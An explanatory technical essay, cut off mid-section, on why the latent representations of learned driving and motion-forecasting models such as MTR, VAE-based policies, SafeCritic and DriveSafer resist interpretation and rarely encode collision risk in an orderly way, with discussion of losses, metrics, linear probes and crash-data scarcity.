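# Why the latent representations of driving models are hard to interpret and to align with safety

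## How a driving model turns a traffic scene into a latent

Learned driving models are neural networks that predict how the traffic around a car will move, or that choose how the car should steer, brake and accelerate. In many of them, an encoder compresses the scene (the recent positions of road users, the lanes and the traffic lights) into a vector of numbers, the latent, and a decoder computes predicted trajectories or an image from that vector. A policy, which is a function from observations to driving actions, can also take the latent as input. The latent space is the set of all such vectors. If two scenes produce the same latent, everything computed from the latent alone will be the same for both, even if only one of them ends in a crash.

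Researchers have tried to make these models safer by building risk estimates into the network or by adding a collision penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when predicted trajectories come too close to each other or to obstacles. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating dangerous test scenes, states that such techniques often improve performance but that the latents "remain difficult to interpret or align with safety-relevant structure". This claim is one sentence in the paper's survey of earlier work, with no measurement attached, and it motivates the paper's own alternative, a latent space trained partly on real crashes. The claim may well be right, but "interpret" and "align" are vague, and testing it requires a fairly exact understanding of what a latent is and how training shapes it.

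### One cut-in, from tracks to trajectories

Suppose the ego vehicle, the one the model drives, is travelling at 20 m/s, and a car in the next lane is about to move in 12 m ahead of it. Motion forecasting models predict what that car will do from its past motion and the map. One such model is the Motion Transformer (MTR), which Shi, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*. It uses one second of past motion to predict the next eight seconds. An ensemble of MTR variants won the 2022 prediction challenge run by the robotaxi company Waymo, and *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) lists two successors that won in 2023 and 2024. Stoler and colleagues also built their encoder on MTR.

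MTR shifts all coordinates so that the car about to cut in sits at the origin. It represents each road user's past second as a list of states, which give position, size, heading and velocity at every tenth of a second. It divides the map into polylines (chains of points), each about 10 m long, and takes the 768 nearest. A small network turns every state or point into a vector. For each road user and each polyline, max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each vector entry, and a linear layer converts the result to 256 numbers. Any one of a road user's 256 numbers can therefore mix speed, heading, size and position from whichever moments gave the largest values.

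Six attention layers mix these vectors further. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted combination of others, using weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Shi and colleagues restricted the mixing to each vector's 16 nearest neighbours because they considered local relations, such as that between two parallel lanes, most important for a manoeuvre like a lane change. Attention over the whole scene also ran out of memory at 768 map lines. After the mixing, the vector for the cutting-in car can carry information about the ego vehicle behind it, the lane markings, and perhaps the slow lorry that prompted the manoeuvre. A side branch predicts one rough future for every road user and feeds it back into the vectors, which then form the latent.

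The decoder starts from 64 "intention points", which Shi and colleagues found by clustering the end points of real trajectories. One might lie 150 m straight ahead, another 150 m ahead and a lane to the left. For each point, the decoder uses the latent to draft a trajectory, then revises it over six layers using the 128 map lines closest to the draft. This produces 64 trajectories, each with a probability. A filter reduces them to six by discarding those that end within 2.5 m of a more probable one. For our scene, a sensible output might give a probability of 0.6 to the car staying in its lane, 0.3 to the cut-in, and the rest to variants of the two.

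Two proposals make a model's candidate futures readable, but neither attaches a meaning to the individual numbers that encode the scene. Shi and colleagues credit part of MTR's accuracy to the explicit meaning of its intention points. But Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) argue in *Recall to Predict* that an end point without the path that leads to it weakens interpretability. Their model instead retrieves whole trajectories from a stored bank, which an analyst can inspect before decoding begins.

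### What the loss and the scores measure

Training compares the decoder's output with what the car really did. It picks the intention point closest to the car's actual end position; call it *h*. For every future moment the decoder has produced a two-dimensional bell curve over positions for *h*, with centre μ and spread Σ, and a probability *p*. The loss at that moment is

$$L = -\log \mathcal{N}(y;\ \mu_h, \Sigma_h) \;-\; \log p_h$$

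where *y* is the true position. The bell-curve term falls when the centre is close to the truth and the spread fits the size of the error. The probability term falls as the model puts more weight on the intention that came true. As Shi and colleagues set out in their appendix, the full training loss adds up this quantity over the decoder layers, together with the error of the side branch.

The loss formula has no term for danger. With the same bell curve, an error of one metre towards the ego vehicle adds exactly as much to the loss as an error of one metre in the opposite direction. Training therefore encourages the model to keep information about danger only as far as it helps to predict motion. It often does help, because drivers brake when a gap closes, but nothing in the loss makes the model arrange this information in an orderly way.

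The standard scores are just as neutral. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, define them for a model that outputs several trajectories:

- minADE (minimum average displacement error) is the distance between the real trajectory and the closest predicted one, averaged over all time steps.
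- minFDE (minimum final displacement error) is the same distance at the last time step only.
- The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted trajectory comes close enough to the truth at a given moment. At eight seconds, close enough means within 3 m sideways and 6 m lengthways. The limits apply in full to road users that start at 11 m/s or faster and shrink to half for very slow ones.

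For vehicles in Waymo's test set, MTR reached a minADE of 0.76 m, a minFDE of 1.53 m and a miss rate of 15.1%. These results are good, but the 6 m tolerance used for the miss rate is wide for our purposes because it is half the gap in the cut-in scene.

All three scores also take the best of a model's guesses. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE keeps improving as a model makes more guesses, whatever probabilities it assigns to them. A model could give the cut-in a probability of 1% and still get a perfect minADE. They added a score that penalises confident errors, and another, the overlap rate, that counts predicted trajectories running through other road users, which collision penalties are meant to reduce. Their neural baseline produced such a trajectory for 27.9% of the vehicles in the standard validation set.

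### Variational autoencoders and policies

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a latent by compressing and reconstructing its input instead of forecasting. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent number. During training, the model draws a sample from that distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the sample. The loss has a reconstruction term, which measures how much the reconstruction differs from the input, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed standard bell curve. Storing a detail increases the KL term, so the model tends to drop details that barely improve the reconstruction. Giving the KL term more weight encourages each latent number to represent a separate feature, but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

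Kargar and Kyrki (2021), in *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a VAE on bird's-eye images of simulated traffic. Each image covers 50 m by 50 m in 64 by 64 pixels and 11 channels, about 45,000 values, which the encoder reduces to 20 numbers. Each pixel is nearly 80 cm wide, so an ordinary car fills about 13 of the 4,096 pixels. If a gap shrinks by half a metre, the image hardly changes, and a VAE trained only on reconstruction could omit that change from the latent with almost no increase in its loss. Kargar and Kyrki also trained their decoder to predict the motion of other vehicles and a plan for the ego vehicle, which gives the state of nearby cars more weight in the loss.

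Their policy takes the 20 means as input. It is a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each available setting of throttle, brake and steering, and then picks the best. The reward includes penalties for collisions, for leaving the lane and for running red lights. As the gap closes in our scene, braking ought to gain in estimated value. It can do so only if the 20 numbers differ between a wide gap and a narrow one, or if the policy gets the difference from some other input. (Kargar and Kyrki did add one, a hazard signal.)

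### What a linear probe can and cannot show

To find out whether a latent holds a given property, researchers often train a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the latent as input while the encoder's weights stay fixed. To probe for the cut-in, they would collect a few thousand scenes, half of them followed by a cut-in within three seconds, and run the encoder on all of them. They would then fit a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·z + b* is positive when the latent *z* comes from a cut-in scene and negative otherwise. If this rule also sorts new scenes correctly, a single direction in the latent space separates cut-ins from the rest. Researchers keep the probe linear because a deep network might compute the property from the positions and speeds in the latent, so its success would reveal little about how the latent is organised.

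A probe's accuracy has to be judged against a baseline. If 95 scenes in 100 contain no cut-in, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time, so 96% is a poor result, while 80% might be respectable with balanced classes. A probe can also overfit. Given 256 numbers and a constant, a linear classifier can separate almost any 257 scenes under any labels, even random ones. The probe therefore has to be scored on scenes that were not used to fit it. It also helps to run the same probe on shuffled labels and on latents from an untrained encoder, to see how much accuracy is possible without anything the encoder has learned. A failed probe does not prove that the property is absent from the latent, since it may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

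Even when a probe clearly recovers a property from the latent, the model may not use it. Vehicle size is among MTR's inputs, so a probe could probably recover the length of the cutting-in vehicle. The decoder might still produce the same trajectories for a 4 m hatchback and a 12 m lorry. In the simplest case, the decoder first multiplies the latent by a matrix that maps the direction along which length varies to zero. A probe can then recover length perfectly, but no output depends on it. To find out whether the model uses length, one has to shift the latent along that direction, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the trajectories change.

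### Four questions to ask of a latent

Calling a latent "hard to interpret or align" can therefore refer to several different problems, and a method may fix one without fixing the others.

A latent is *nameable* if a person can say what its parts stand for. For example, one number might track the gap in front of the ego vehicle. MTR's training gives no reason to expect a nameable latent. If the next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, one could rotate the latent space and undo the rotation inside that matrix. The predictions and the prediction loss would stay the same, but each number would stand for something else.

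Distances in a driving model's latent space may not reflect danger. For example, a car cutting in 8 m ahead is dangerous, as is a car in front braking hard, while a car cutting in 40 m ahead is harmless. A latent space ordered by danger would therefore place the 8 m cut-in closer to the hard braking than to the 40 m cut-in. Training on trajectories could easily produce the reverse, because the two cars that cut in follow nearly the same path.

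A latent is *complete* for safety if it keeps the information that separates safe scenes from unsafe ones. If a cut-in at 8 m and one at 12 m give the same latent, it is not complete, because no probe or policy that works from the latent alone can tell the two apart.

The latent may contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. For example, a probe may detect a closing gap in the latent even though the policy brakes no harder than it would for a steady gap.

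### Why public driving logs hold almost no crashes

Most of these questions require examples of danger, and the public datasets contain very few. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 574 hours of driving from six American cities, in more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners that contains 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The researchers instructed their drivers to drive naturally and safely, and left out heavy rain and night because both would have degraded the automatic labelling.

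Waymo's data have a different bias. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) explains that sensors on Waymo's own cars recorded them, so a crash could enter the log only if it happened within range of one of those cars. In *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write that the makers of Waymo's and similar datasets deliberately excluded hazardous scenes. Ettinger and colleagues describe no such exclusion. They searched a far larger corpus for merges, unprotected turns, close encounters and high accelerations, which if anything should have raised the share of tense moments. A simpler explanation is that crashes are rare and that close encounters between careful drivers seldom end in one. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) explains that most of the available data carry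 little information about a rare event, and that the amount of data needed to learn about it grows steeply with its rarity.

Companies that have crash records tend to keep them private. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who work with such data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive asset. Crash datasets contain much of this knowledge, since curating them is expensive and reflects how a company improves its models. The sample is small, but the interviewees' account is consistent with reviews the paper cites, which found that shared datasets contain mostly everyday driving.

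Large public collections of crashes exist, but not in a form that a forecasting model can use. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 31,000 validated crashes of commercial vehicles, recorded as acceleration, rotation and GPS speed. It lacks the positions of other road users, so a model cannot encode a cut-in from it. Other researchers create collisions from ordinary driving logs. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) alters 1,314 Waymo scenes with an existing tool for generating hostile traffic and reports 441 usable collisions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) does the same with nuScenes, another public dataset with few dangerous events.

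How much the shortage of dangerous scenes in training harms prediction is unclear. Wang and colleagues report that MTR has a minFDE of 1.04 m on Waymo's normal traffic and 5.19 m on dangerous scenes that they recorded in a driving simulator, even after they retrained it on such scenes. The larger error therefore cannot come only from a lack of dangerous scenes in training, and the two figures come from different data. Sudden evasive manoeuvres may be harder to predict.

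Because of this shortage, safety labels (marks such as "safe" or "unsafe" on a behaviour or an action) seldom come from real crashes. Researchers instead compute them from a formula, ask a person to judge, or take them from the outcome of a simulation. A probe trained on labels from a time-to-collision formula tests whether the latent contains what the formula measures, which may not be what makes a cut-in dangerous.

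## Penalties on predicted collisions: SafeCritic and its successors

Stoler and colleagues cite only one work on collision penalties, SafeCritic, which researchers at BMW and the University of Amsterdam published in 2019. It is old for the field and deals mostly with pedestrians, but it already contains the basic idea of training a forecasting model both to match recorded movement and to predict fewer collisions. Later models use simpler penalties, and some apply them to the ego vehicle's plan instead of to forecasts of other road users.

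### Generator, discriminator and critic

*SafeCritic* (van der Heiden, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2019) describes a model made of three networks. The first, the generator, produces the forecasts. Its encoder, a recurrent network, reads eight past steps of each person's movement, covering 3.2 seconds, one at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from step to step. The generator also lays a grid around each person, in which each occupied cell holds either another person's hidden state or a code for the type of obstacle there. Attention then gives some cells more weight than others. The decoder, a second recurrent network, takes the person's last hidden state, the weighted grid and a random vector, and predicts the person's movement over the next 4.8 seconds. A new random vector gives a new forecast. The hidden state and the weighted grid together are SafeCritic's latent.

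The discriminator receives a past trajectory and a future one, and learns to tell whether the future was recorded or generated. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies a forecast as recorded, so forecasts become more realistic as the two networks train in turn. This discourages collisions only to the extent that they make a forecast look unusual.

The third network, the critic, scores safety. A standard collision checker can determine whether two generated paths collide, but its yes-or-no result usually stays the same when a path shifts by a centimetre, so it provides no gradient for training the generator. Van der Heiden and colleagues therefore trained the critic to predict the checker's result for the next time step from the forecast so far and the grid. The critic's output changes smoothly with the forecast, so its gradient can be used to train the generator to produce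 paths with lower predicted risk. The researchers could have used the checker's result directly as a reward, but the gradient estimates would have been very noisy.

Another loss term measures the squared distance between the recorded future and the closest of several generated ones. It stabilises training and helps keep the forecasts varied. The paper's conclusion describes the balance between "safe" and "real" as a convex combination, a weighted sum with nonnegative weights that add up to one. It does not give the weights, so readers cannot tell how much realism the model trades for safety.

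### Fewer collisions among pedestrians

Van der Heiden and colleagues used two datasets. UCY consists of three videos of pedestrians, with about 250 people in each. The Stanford Drone Dataset shows various kinds of road user on a university campus. They counted a collision whenever two predicted positions came within 10 cm of each other. The campus videos are less crowded and contain no people that close together, so the main evidence on collisions comes from UCY, which has annotated positions for pedestrians only:

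| UCY video | Recorded paths | SocialGAN | SoPhie | SafeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students3 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Zara1 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| Zara2 | 0.73 | 2.02 | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| Average | 0.28 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 0.62 |

SocialGAN and SoPhie are earlier forecasting models without a critic. The paper defines the metric as a count, so these fractions must be averages or percentages, but it does not specify which. The averages in the table show 2.3 times fewer collisions than SocialGAN and 1.7 times fewer than SoPhie. The paper's claim of three times fewer collisions than the baselines holds for a straight-line extrapolation, which scored 2.88, but not for these two models. Most of the gain comes from one video, Zara1.

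How much of the gain comes from the critic is also unclear, because the collision results include no version of SafeCritic without it, and the attention grid might account for part of the difference. The accuracy results do include that comparison, and the critic made little difference to them. The average error on UCY was 0.39 m without the critic and 0.37 m with it.

The 10 cm threshold makes the results hard to apply to driving. Two pedestrians whose centres are 30 cm apart have already collided, and two cars whose centres are 10 cm apart would occupy almost the same space.

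### A distance penalty for vehicles

Zhu, Khan and Cremers (2023), in *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction at Intersections using State and Intention Information*, use a formula instead of a critic. Their model forecasts all vehicles at an intersection from each one's position, heading and intended direction (left, right or straight on), without any past motion. A few layers turn each vehicle's input into a latent, and further layers mix in the latents of the other vehicles. The loss has an imitation term, which adds up the distances between predicted and recorded positions over time and averages them over the vehicles. To this it adds a penalty for every pair of vehicles *i* and *j*:

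$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda - \min_t \lVert S_i^t - S_j^t \rVert\right)$$

Here *S* is a predicted position at time *t*, and λ is a safety threshold.

Suppose λ is 4 m. If two predicted trajectories never come closer than 4.5 m, the penalty is 0 and moving either one by a few centimetres doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero. If their closest distance is 3.1 m, the penalty is 4 − 3.1 = 0.9. Moving one of the two closest positions 10 cm directly away from the other lowers the penalty to 0.8, provided no other moment is then closer. The gradient therefore has size 1, and training pushes the two positions apart. Positions at every other moment get a gradient of zero, even if the vehicles are only 3.2 m apart at that moment. The gradient has the same size whether the closest distance is 0.5 m or 3.9 m.

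The formula treats vehicles as points, so it can rank situations wrongly, and even a latent space ordered exactly by this penalty would not be ordered by danger. Two cars 4.5 m long, one behind the other, touch when their centres are 4.5 m apart, yet the penalty is 0. Two cars 1.8 m wide that pass in neighbouring lanes with their centres 3.1 m apart have 1.3 m of space between them and get a penalty of 0.9. Raising λ would penalise the touching cars, but it would also increase the penalty for ordinary passing.

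Zhu and colleagues trained the same model with and without the penalty on inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. At the Bendplatz intersection, the penalty reduced the collision rate from 0.101 to 0.075 and barely changed the average displacement error, which went from 1.11 m to 1.10 m. At Frankenburg, it reduced the collision rate from 0.112 to 0.072 but raised the average displacement error from 1.75 m to 1.85 m. A low collision rate means little if the predictions are inaccurate. The comparison model with the lowest collision rate at Bendplatz, 0.043, had a miss rate of 0.816.

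They also used the forecasts as plans in the driving simulator CARLA, where a controller steered every vehicle along its predicted trajectory. Adding the penalty raised the distance driven per collision between vehicles from 754 to 3,915 (presumably metres). This fivefold gain depended on also training on examples with noise added to the vehicle's position. Without those examples, the penalty raised that distance only from 722 to 925, and collisions with barriers became more frequent.

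*SceneAware* (Bai and Shim, 2025) still has the problem that SafeCritic needed its critic to solve. It forecasts pedestrian trajectories and adds a penalty of 30 for each predicted point outside the walkable area. As written, this penalty changes only when a point crosses the boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and it cannot guide training. Bai and Shim report no comparison with and without the penalty, so it is unclear whether it had any effect.

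### DriveSafer: penalties on the ego vehicle's plan

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, started from DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses camera and lidar data. DiffusionDrive takes a few typical trajectories, adds noise to them, and then removes the noise in two steps to arrive at a plan. Sural and Rajkumar added three losses to its training:

- The drivable-area loss is the share of planned positions that lie off the drivable part of the map.
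- The collision loss averages max(0, *d*<sub>col</sub> − *d*) over all planned moments and all surrounding road users, where *d* is the distance between the ego vehicle's planned position and the other road user's recorded one, and *d*<sub>col</sub> is a threshold.
- The comfort loss grows when the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds a limit.

The collision loss gives a gradient at every moment when the plan comes too close to somebody, while the intersection model's penalty gives a gradient only at the closest moment. The drivable-area loss uses a map of zeros and ones, so as written it has the same flat gradient as the penalty in SceneAware.

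DriveSafer also checks its plans while driving. It creates alternatives by varying the best plan's heading and speed by 5% and shifting it sideways by less than a metre, and it adds the planner's second- and third-ranked plans. It scores these alternatives using the map and forecasts of other road users' movements, then picks the safest.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans for recorded urban scenes, a plan gets zero points if it leads to a collision, leaves the drivable area or goes in a clearly wrong direction. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 653 of 12,146 test scenes and DriveSafer in 340, which is 48% fewer. The overall score rose from 88.1 to 90.3. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Drivable-area failures fell by 294 (from 448 to 154), while total failures fell by 313. The collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3, and the score for time to collision fell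 from 94.7 to 94.6.

Sural and Rajkumar report no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The check that runs while driving could produce this pattern by itself, since it compares alternatives with the map. The flat gradient of the drivable-area loss makes this more plausible, although an implementation could restore the gradient by smoothing the map. DriveSafer is therefore weak evidence that penalties in training make a planner safer.

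### Forecasts that make other drivers look too friendly

Fewer predicted collisions are not always an improvement. Wang and colleagues, who propose a risk-aware predictor, argue that models trained on data without hazardous scenes predict "friendlier" behavior from other road users than actually occurs. In such data, a predicted accident is almost always wrong. They accept that friendly forecasts make sense in most traffic and improve the usual scores. But in their simulator recordings, drivers who faced a sudden hazard braked and swerved harder than drivers in Waymo's data. They also argue that drivers then care more about avoiding a crash than staying in their lane. If a forecast leaves out these movements, the planner gets no warning of the most dangerous situations.

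A collision penalty on forecasts can make this worse, as the loss of the intersection model shows. Suppose a scene has four vehicles, two of which actually passed 3.1 m apart at one moment and otherwise stayed more than 4 m apart. With λ at 4 m, a perfect forecast has an imitation loss of 0 and a penalty of 0.9. If the forecast instead places one of the two cars 0.9 m farther from the other at that moment, the imitation loss, averaged over the four vehicles, rises to 0.9/4, or about 0.23, and the penalty falls to 0. Simply adding the two terms gives the wrong forecast the lower total loss. The 10 cm increase in displacement error at Frankenburg is consistent with this effect, but it may have other causes, and a network cannot adjust every scene separately.

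In ordinary traffic, however, forecasts tend to contain too many collisions. On UCY, the average collision figure was 0.28 for the recorded paths and 0.62 for SafeCritic's forecasts, so reducing collisions brought the forecasts closer to reality. Van der Heiden and colleagues argue that a model should predict collisions where they are likely. Penalizing predicted collisions helps as long as forecasts contain more of them than real traffic does, but it does harm in scenes where a crash is about to happen. Neither Van der Heiden's group nor Zhu's tested its forecasts on recorded crashes, so the size of the harm is unknown.

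Penalties on the ego vehicle's plan do not have this problem. DriveSafer's collision loss compares the plan with the recorded positions of other road users, so it does not reward the model for predicting that they will keep their distance. In the cut-in scene, such a loss favours a plan that brakes, without changing the predicted probability of the cut-in. The intersection model in CARLA is a special case because it controls every vehicle. If it predicts that two vehicles will keep their distance, the controller tries to make them do so, which may explain why the penalty worked so much better there than on recorded traffic.

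Friendly forecasts can still affect DriveSafer because its check while driving relies on forecasts of other road users. If these leave out the cut-in, a dangerous plan can get a good score. The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) makes this less likely by computing collision risk over several predicted futures, including improbable but dangerous ones. Its average collision rate fell from 0.12% to 0.07%, though its path deviated slightly more from the human driver's. This works only if the predictor still produces the dangerous futures, which a penalty on forecasts could have removed.

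### Why the penalties leave the layout of the latent open

All these penalties act on trajectories, so one can still rotate the latent and undo the rotation in the next layer, as with MTR. The same holds for far more than rotations. Take a trained model with encoder *E* and decoder *D*, so that a scene *x* has the latent *E(x)* and the trajectories *D(E(x))*. Let *T* be any invertible map, meaning a transformation of the latent that one can undo exactly. Now build a second model with

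$$E'(x) = T(E(x)), \qquad D'(z) = D(T^{-1}(z)).$$

For every scene its output is

$$D'(E'(x)) = D\big(T^{-1}(T(E(x)))\big) = D(E(x)),$$

which is exactly what the first model produces. The imitation loss, the distance penalty and DriveSafer's three losses depend only on the trajectories, so they are also the same. (SafeCritic's critic receives the grid as well, so there one has to undo *T* in the critic too.) Nothing in the loss favours the first latent over the second.

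For example, a latent might hold just two numbers, the ego vehicle's speed in m/s and the gap to the car in front in metres. In scenes A and B the gap is 0.4 seconds of travel, which is dangerous. In scene C it is 1.3 seconds. Rotating the latent by 45 degrees turns speed *s* and gap *g* into (*s* − *g*)/√2 and (*s* + *g*)/√2, and a stretch then multiplies the second number by ten.

| Scene | Speed, gap | Rotated | Rotated and stretched |
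|---|---|---|---|
| A (dangerous) | 20, 8 | 8.5, 19.8 | 8.5, 198.0 |
| B (dangerous) | 25, 10 | 10.6, 24.7 | 10.6, 247.5 |
| C (harmless) | 12, 16 | −2.8, 19.8 | −2.8, 198.0 |
| Distance from A to B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 49.5 |
| Distance from A to C | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

After the rotation, each number in the latent mixes speed and gap, so we can no longer name what it measures, but all distances stay the same. The stretch then moves the dangerous scene A closer to the harmless scene C than to the other dangerous scene, so an analyst looking for dangerous scenes near A would find C first. Even the original distances depend on an arbitrary choice of units, because measuring speed in km/h would also stretch the space.

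A linear probe, by contrast, can give the same output after both steps if its weights are adjusted. Suppose a probe labels a scene dangerous when 0.5*s* − *g* is positive, meaning that the gap is shorter than the distance travelled in half a second. Its output is 2 for A, 2.5 for B and −10 for C. On the rotated and stretched latent, the weights 1.06 and −0.035 give the same three values up to rounding. In general, if an invertible matrix *M* transforms the latent, the probe with weights (*M*ᵀ)⁻¹*w* gives exactly the output that *w* gave before. A trained probe may not match exactly, because many training procedures penalise large weights and a stretch changes how large the weights need to be. An invertible map that bends the space can leave no linear probe that works.

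An invertible map of the latent does not change whether the latent contains all the information needed for safety, or whether the output depends on what the latent contains. Collision penalties can therefore improve both properties. If cut-ins at 8 m and 12 m share the same latent and the resulting plan leads to a collision in one of them, the penalty favours an encoder that gives the two scenes different latents.

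### What narrows the choice of layout

The argument shows that the loss guarantees no particular layout, but the latent may still have structure, because real networks cannot produce every transformed version of it. The hidden layers of the intersection model replace negative values with zero, so they could not output the −2.8 that the rotation produces for scene C. They could still stretch any of their values, which was the step that distorted the distances, because the next layer can shrink the matching weights. In SafeCritic, the entries of a hidden state lie between −1 and 1, which limits stretching too. A map that bends the space strongly would also need a decoder flexible enough to undo it.

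In a variational autoencoder, the KL term depends on the latent itself, so a tenfold stretch would change the loss. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that in theory a rotation leaves the loss unchanged, because the standard bell curve looks the same from every side. In practice, the encoder adds independent noise to each latent number, which breaks this symmetry. They show that the noise pushes the decoder towards a layout in which each latent number changes the output in a direction at right angles to the others, much like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The "accident" in the title is that designers probably chose independent noise for convenience.

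This preference can be partial. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation and optimization* (2026) examines the latents of 96 orientations, which form a ring. With independent noise for each latent number, the ring became a rounded square with its sides parallel to the latent axes, and 75% of its segments lay within 22.5 degrees of an axis, compared with 50% for segments pointing in random directions. With equal noise in all directions, the ring did not line up with the axes. Even if the axes aligned perfectly with the directions of greatest variation, an analyst would not necessarily get a latent number that tracks the gap, because the shape of the road may account for far more of the variation in a bird's-eye image of traffic than the gap does.

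The optimizer also matters. Adam, which van der Heiden and colleagues used, scales the step for each weight separately, so its updates differ between a latent and its rotated copy.

The best evidence on how far such preferences can be trusted comes from work on disentanglement, where each latent number should track one factor behind the data, such as the size or position of an object. This property is close to what makes a latent nameable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first prove a stronger version of the argument above. If a latent has two or more numbers and they are statistically independent, infinitely many invertible maps make every new number depend on every old one without changing the latent's overall distribution. Unlabelled data alone therefore cannot determine which version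 is disentangled. The paper adds that disentanglement may still succeed in practice, because networks and data have structure that favours some solutions.

They then tested this on more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, six settings of each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of simple images. The variant explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and variant and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce a readable latent and an unreadable one. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they used labels to choose a model's settings, those settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score, but only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset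 and score. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

These percentages may not hold for driving models, since traffic is more complex than simple images and none of the 12,000 models had a collision penalty. But an analyst who wants to know where a latent represents the gap should probably still label the gap and test for it. This is easy with driving logs, because the gap can be calculated from the recorded positions.

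### Nobody has examined these latents

None of the four papers that add collision penalties tested what its latent contains or how it is arranged. Van der Heiden and colleagues came closest by plotting SafeCritic's attention weights, which show which neighbours and obstacles receive the most weight in a person's forecast, but not what the hidden states encode. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* concludes from its lower collision rate that the training encourages the latent to encode futures relevant to collisions. The lower rate is reasonable evidence that the output depends on such information, but it cannot show how the latent is arranged.

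Stoler and colleagues' claim that such latents remain hard to interpret is therefore plausible but untested for the one penalty they cite. Testing it would not take much work, because Zhu and colleagues released their code and trained the same network with and without the penalty. One could train the same kind of linear probe on each network's latents to predict whether two vehicles later came within 4 m of each other, then compare the probes' accuracy on recordings that neither the networks nor the probes had seen.

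## Risk as an explicit input: a trajectory predictor and a driving policy

A network trained with a collision penalty has to learn its own estimate of danger, which may end up anywhere in its latent representation. Some researchers instead estimate risk separately and give the model the estimate as an input, so that at least one quantity it uses has a known meaning. In the trajectory predictor and the driving policy discussed here, the estimate depends almost entirely on what the model already observes, such as positions and speeds, so it adds little information. Any benefit would come from making danger easier for the network to use.

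### A risk number from the driver's point of view

Wang and colleagues wanted to predict how drivers react in an emergency, so they needed a measure of danger as a driver perceives it. They adapted one from driving psychology. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, treat perceived risk as the driver's subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. They describe the probability with the driver's risk field, a surface over the road that is high near the car and falls off along the path the car would follow if its speed and steering stayed the same. In the version for the trajectory predictor, the height of the field is

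$$\mathrm{DRF}(s,t) = A\left(\frac{s_{\max}-s}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\right)^2 \exp\left(\frac{-t^2}{2\sigma(s)^2}\right)$$

where *s* is the distance along that path, *t* is the sideways distance from it, and σ, the width of the field, is a linear function of *s*. The formula applies between *s*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>max</sub>. Beyond *s*<sub>max</sub>, which grows with speed, the field is zero.

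Suppose the ego vehicle's field in the cut-in scene reaches 60 m ahead, with *A* = 1, *s*<sub>min</sub> = 2 m and σ = 1.5 m. While the other car is still in the next lane, 12 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side, the field at its position is about 0.05. The value rises to 0.68 once the car has moved fully into the ego vehicle's lane. A car 40 m ahead in the same lane would get 0.12. Despite its name, this "probability" is not a measured crash frequency. It also ignores how fast the gap is closing, so the car 12 m ahead gets 0.68 whether it is pulling away or braking hard.

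Closing speed affects the collision cost, which is a weighted sum of a fixed amount for any collision, the other vehicle's kinetic energy, and a term for its relative speed. The risk number is the sum of probability times cost over all surrounding road users. This formula makes the number easy to interpret, but how it ranks scenes depends on the designers' choices. If a 20-tonne lorry and a 1.5-tonne car drive ahead at the same speed and distance, the lorry gets a higher risk number because it has about 13 times the kinetic energy, although the driver behind is no more likely to hit it. The risk field is also based on little data. Kolekar and colleagues estimated its parameters from one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove ten laps normally and ten laps faster, though they then compared the model's behaviour with published studies of seven driving situations.

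### Three places where risk enters the predictor

Wang and colleagues started from MTR and added risk in three places:

- In the encoder, the probability, cost and risk that each surrounding road user poses form a third kind of input, next to past motion and map lines. A separate small network turns them into vectors, and attention then mixes these with the other vectors.
- In the decoder, each intention point comes with a preset risk level. One version of the model uses the levels 300, 600 and 999, and another uses 300, 500, 650 and 999, where 999 stands for a collision. With 16 intention points, the decoder therefore drafts 48 or 64 trajectories, one for every combination of end point and risk level.
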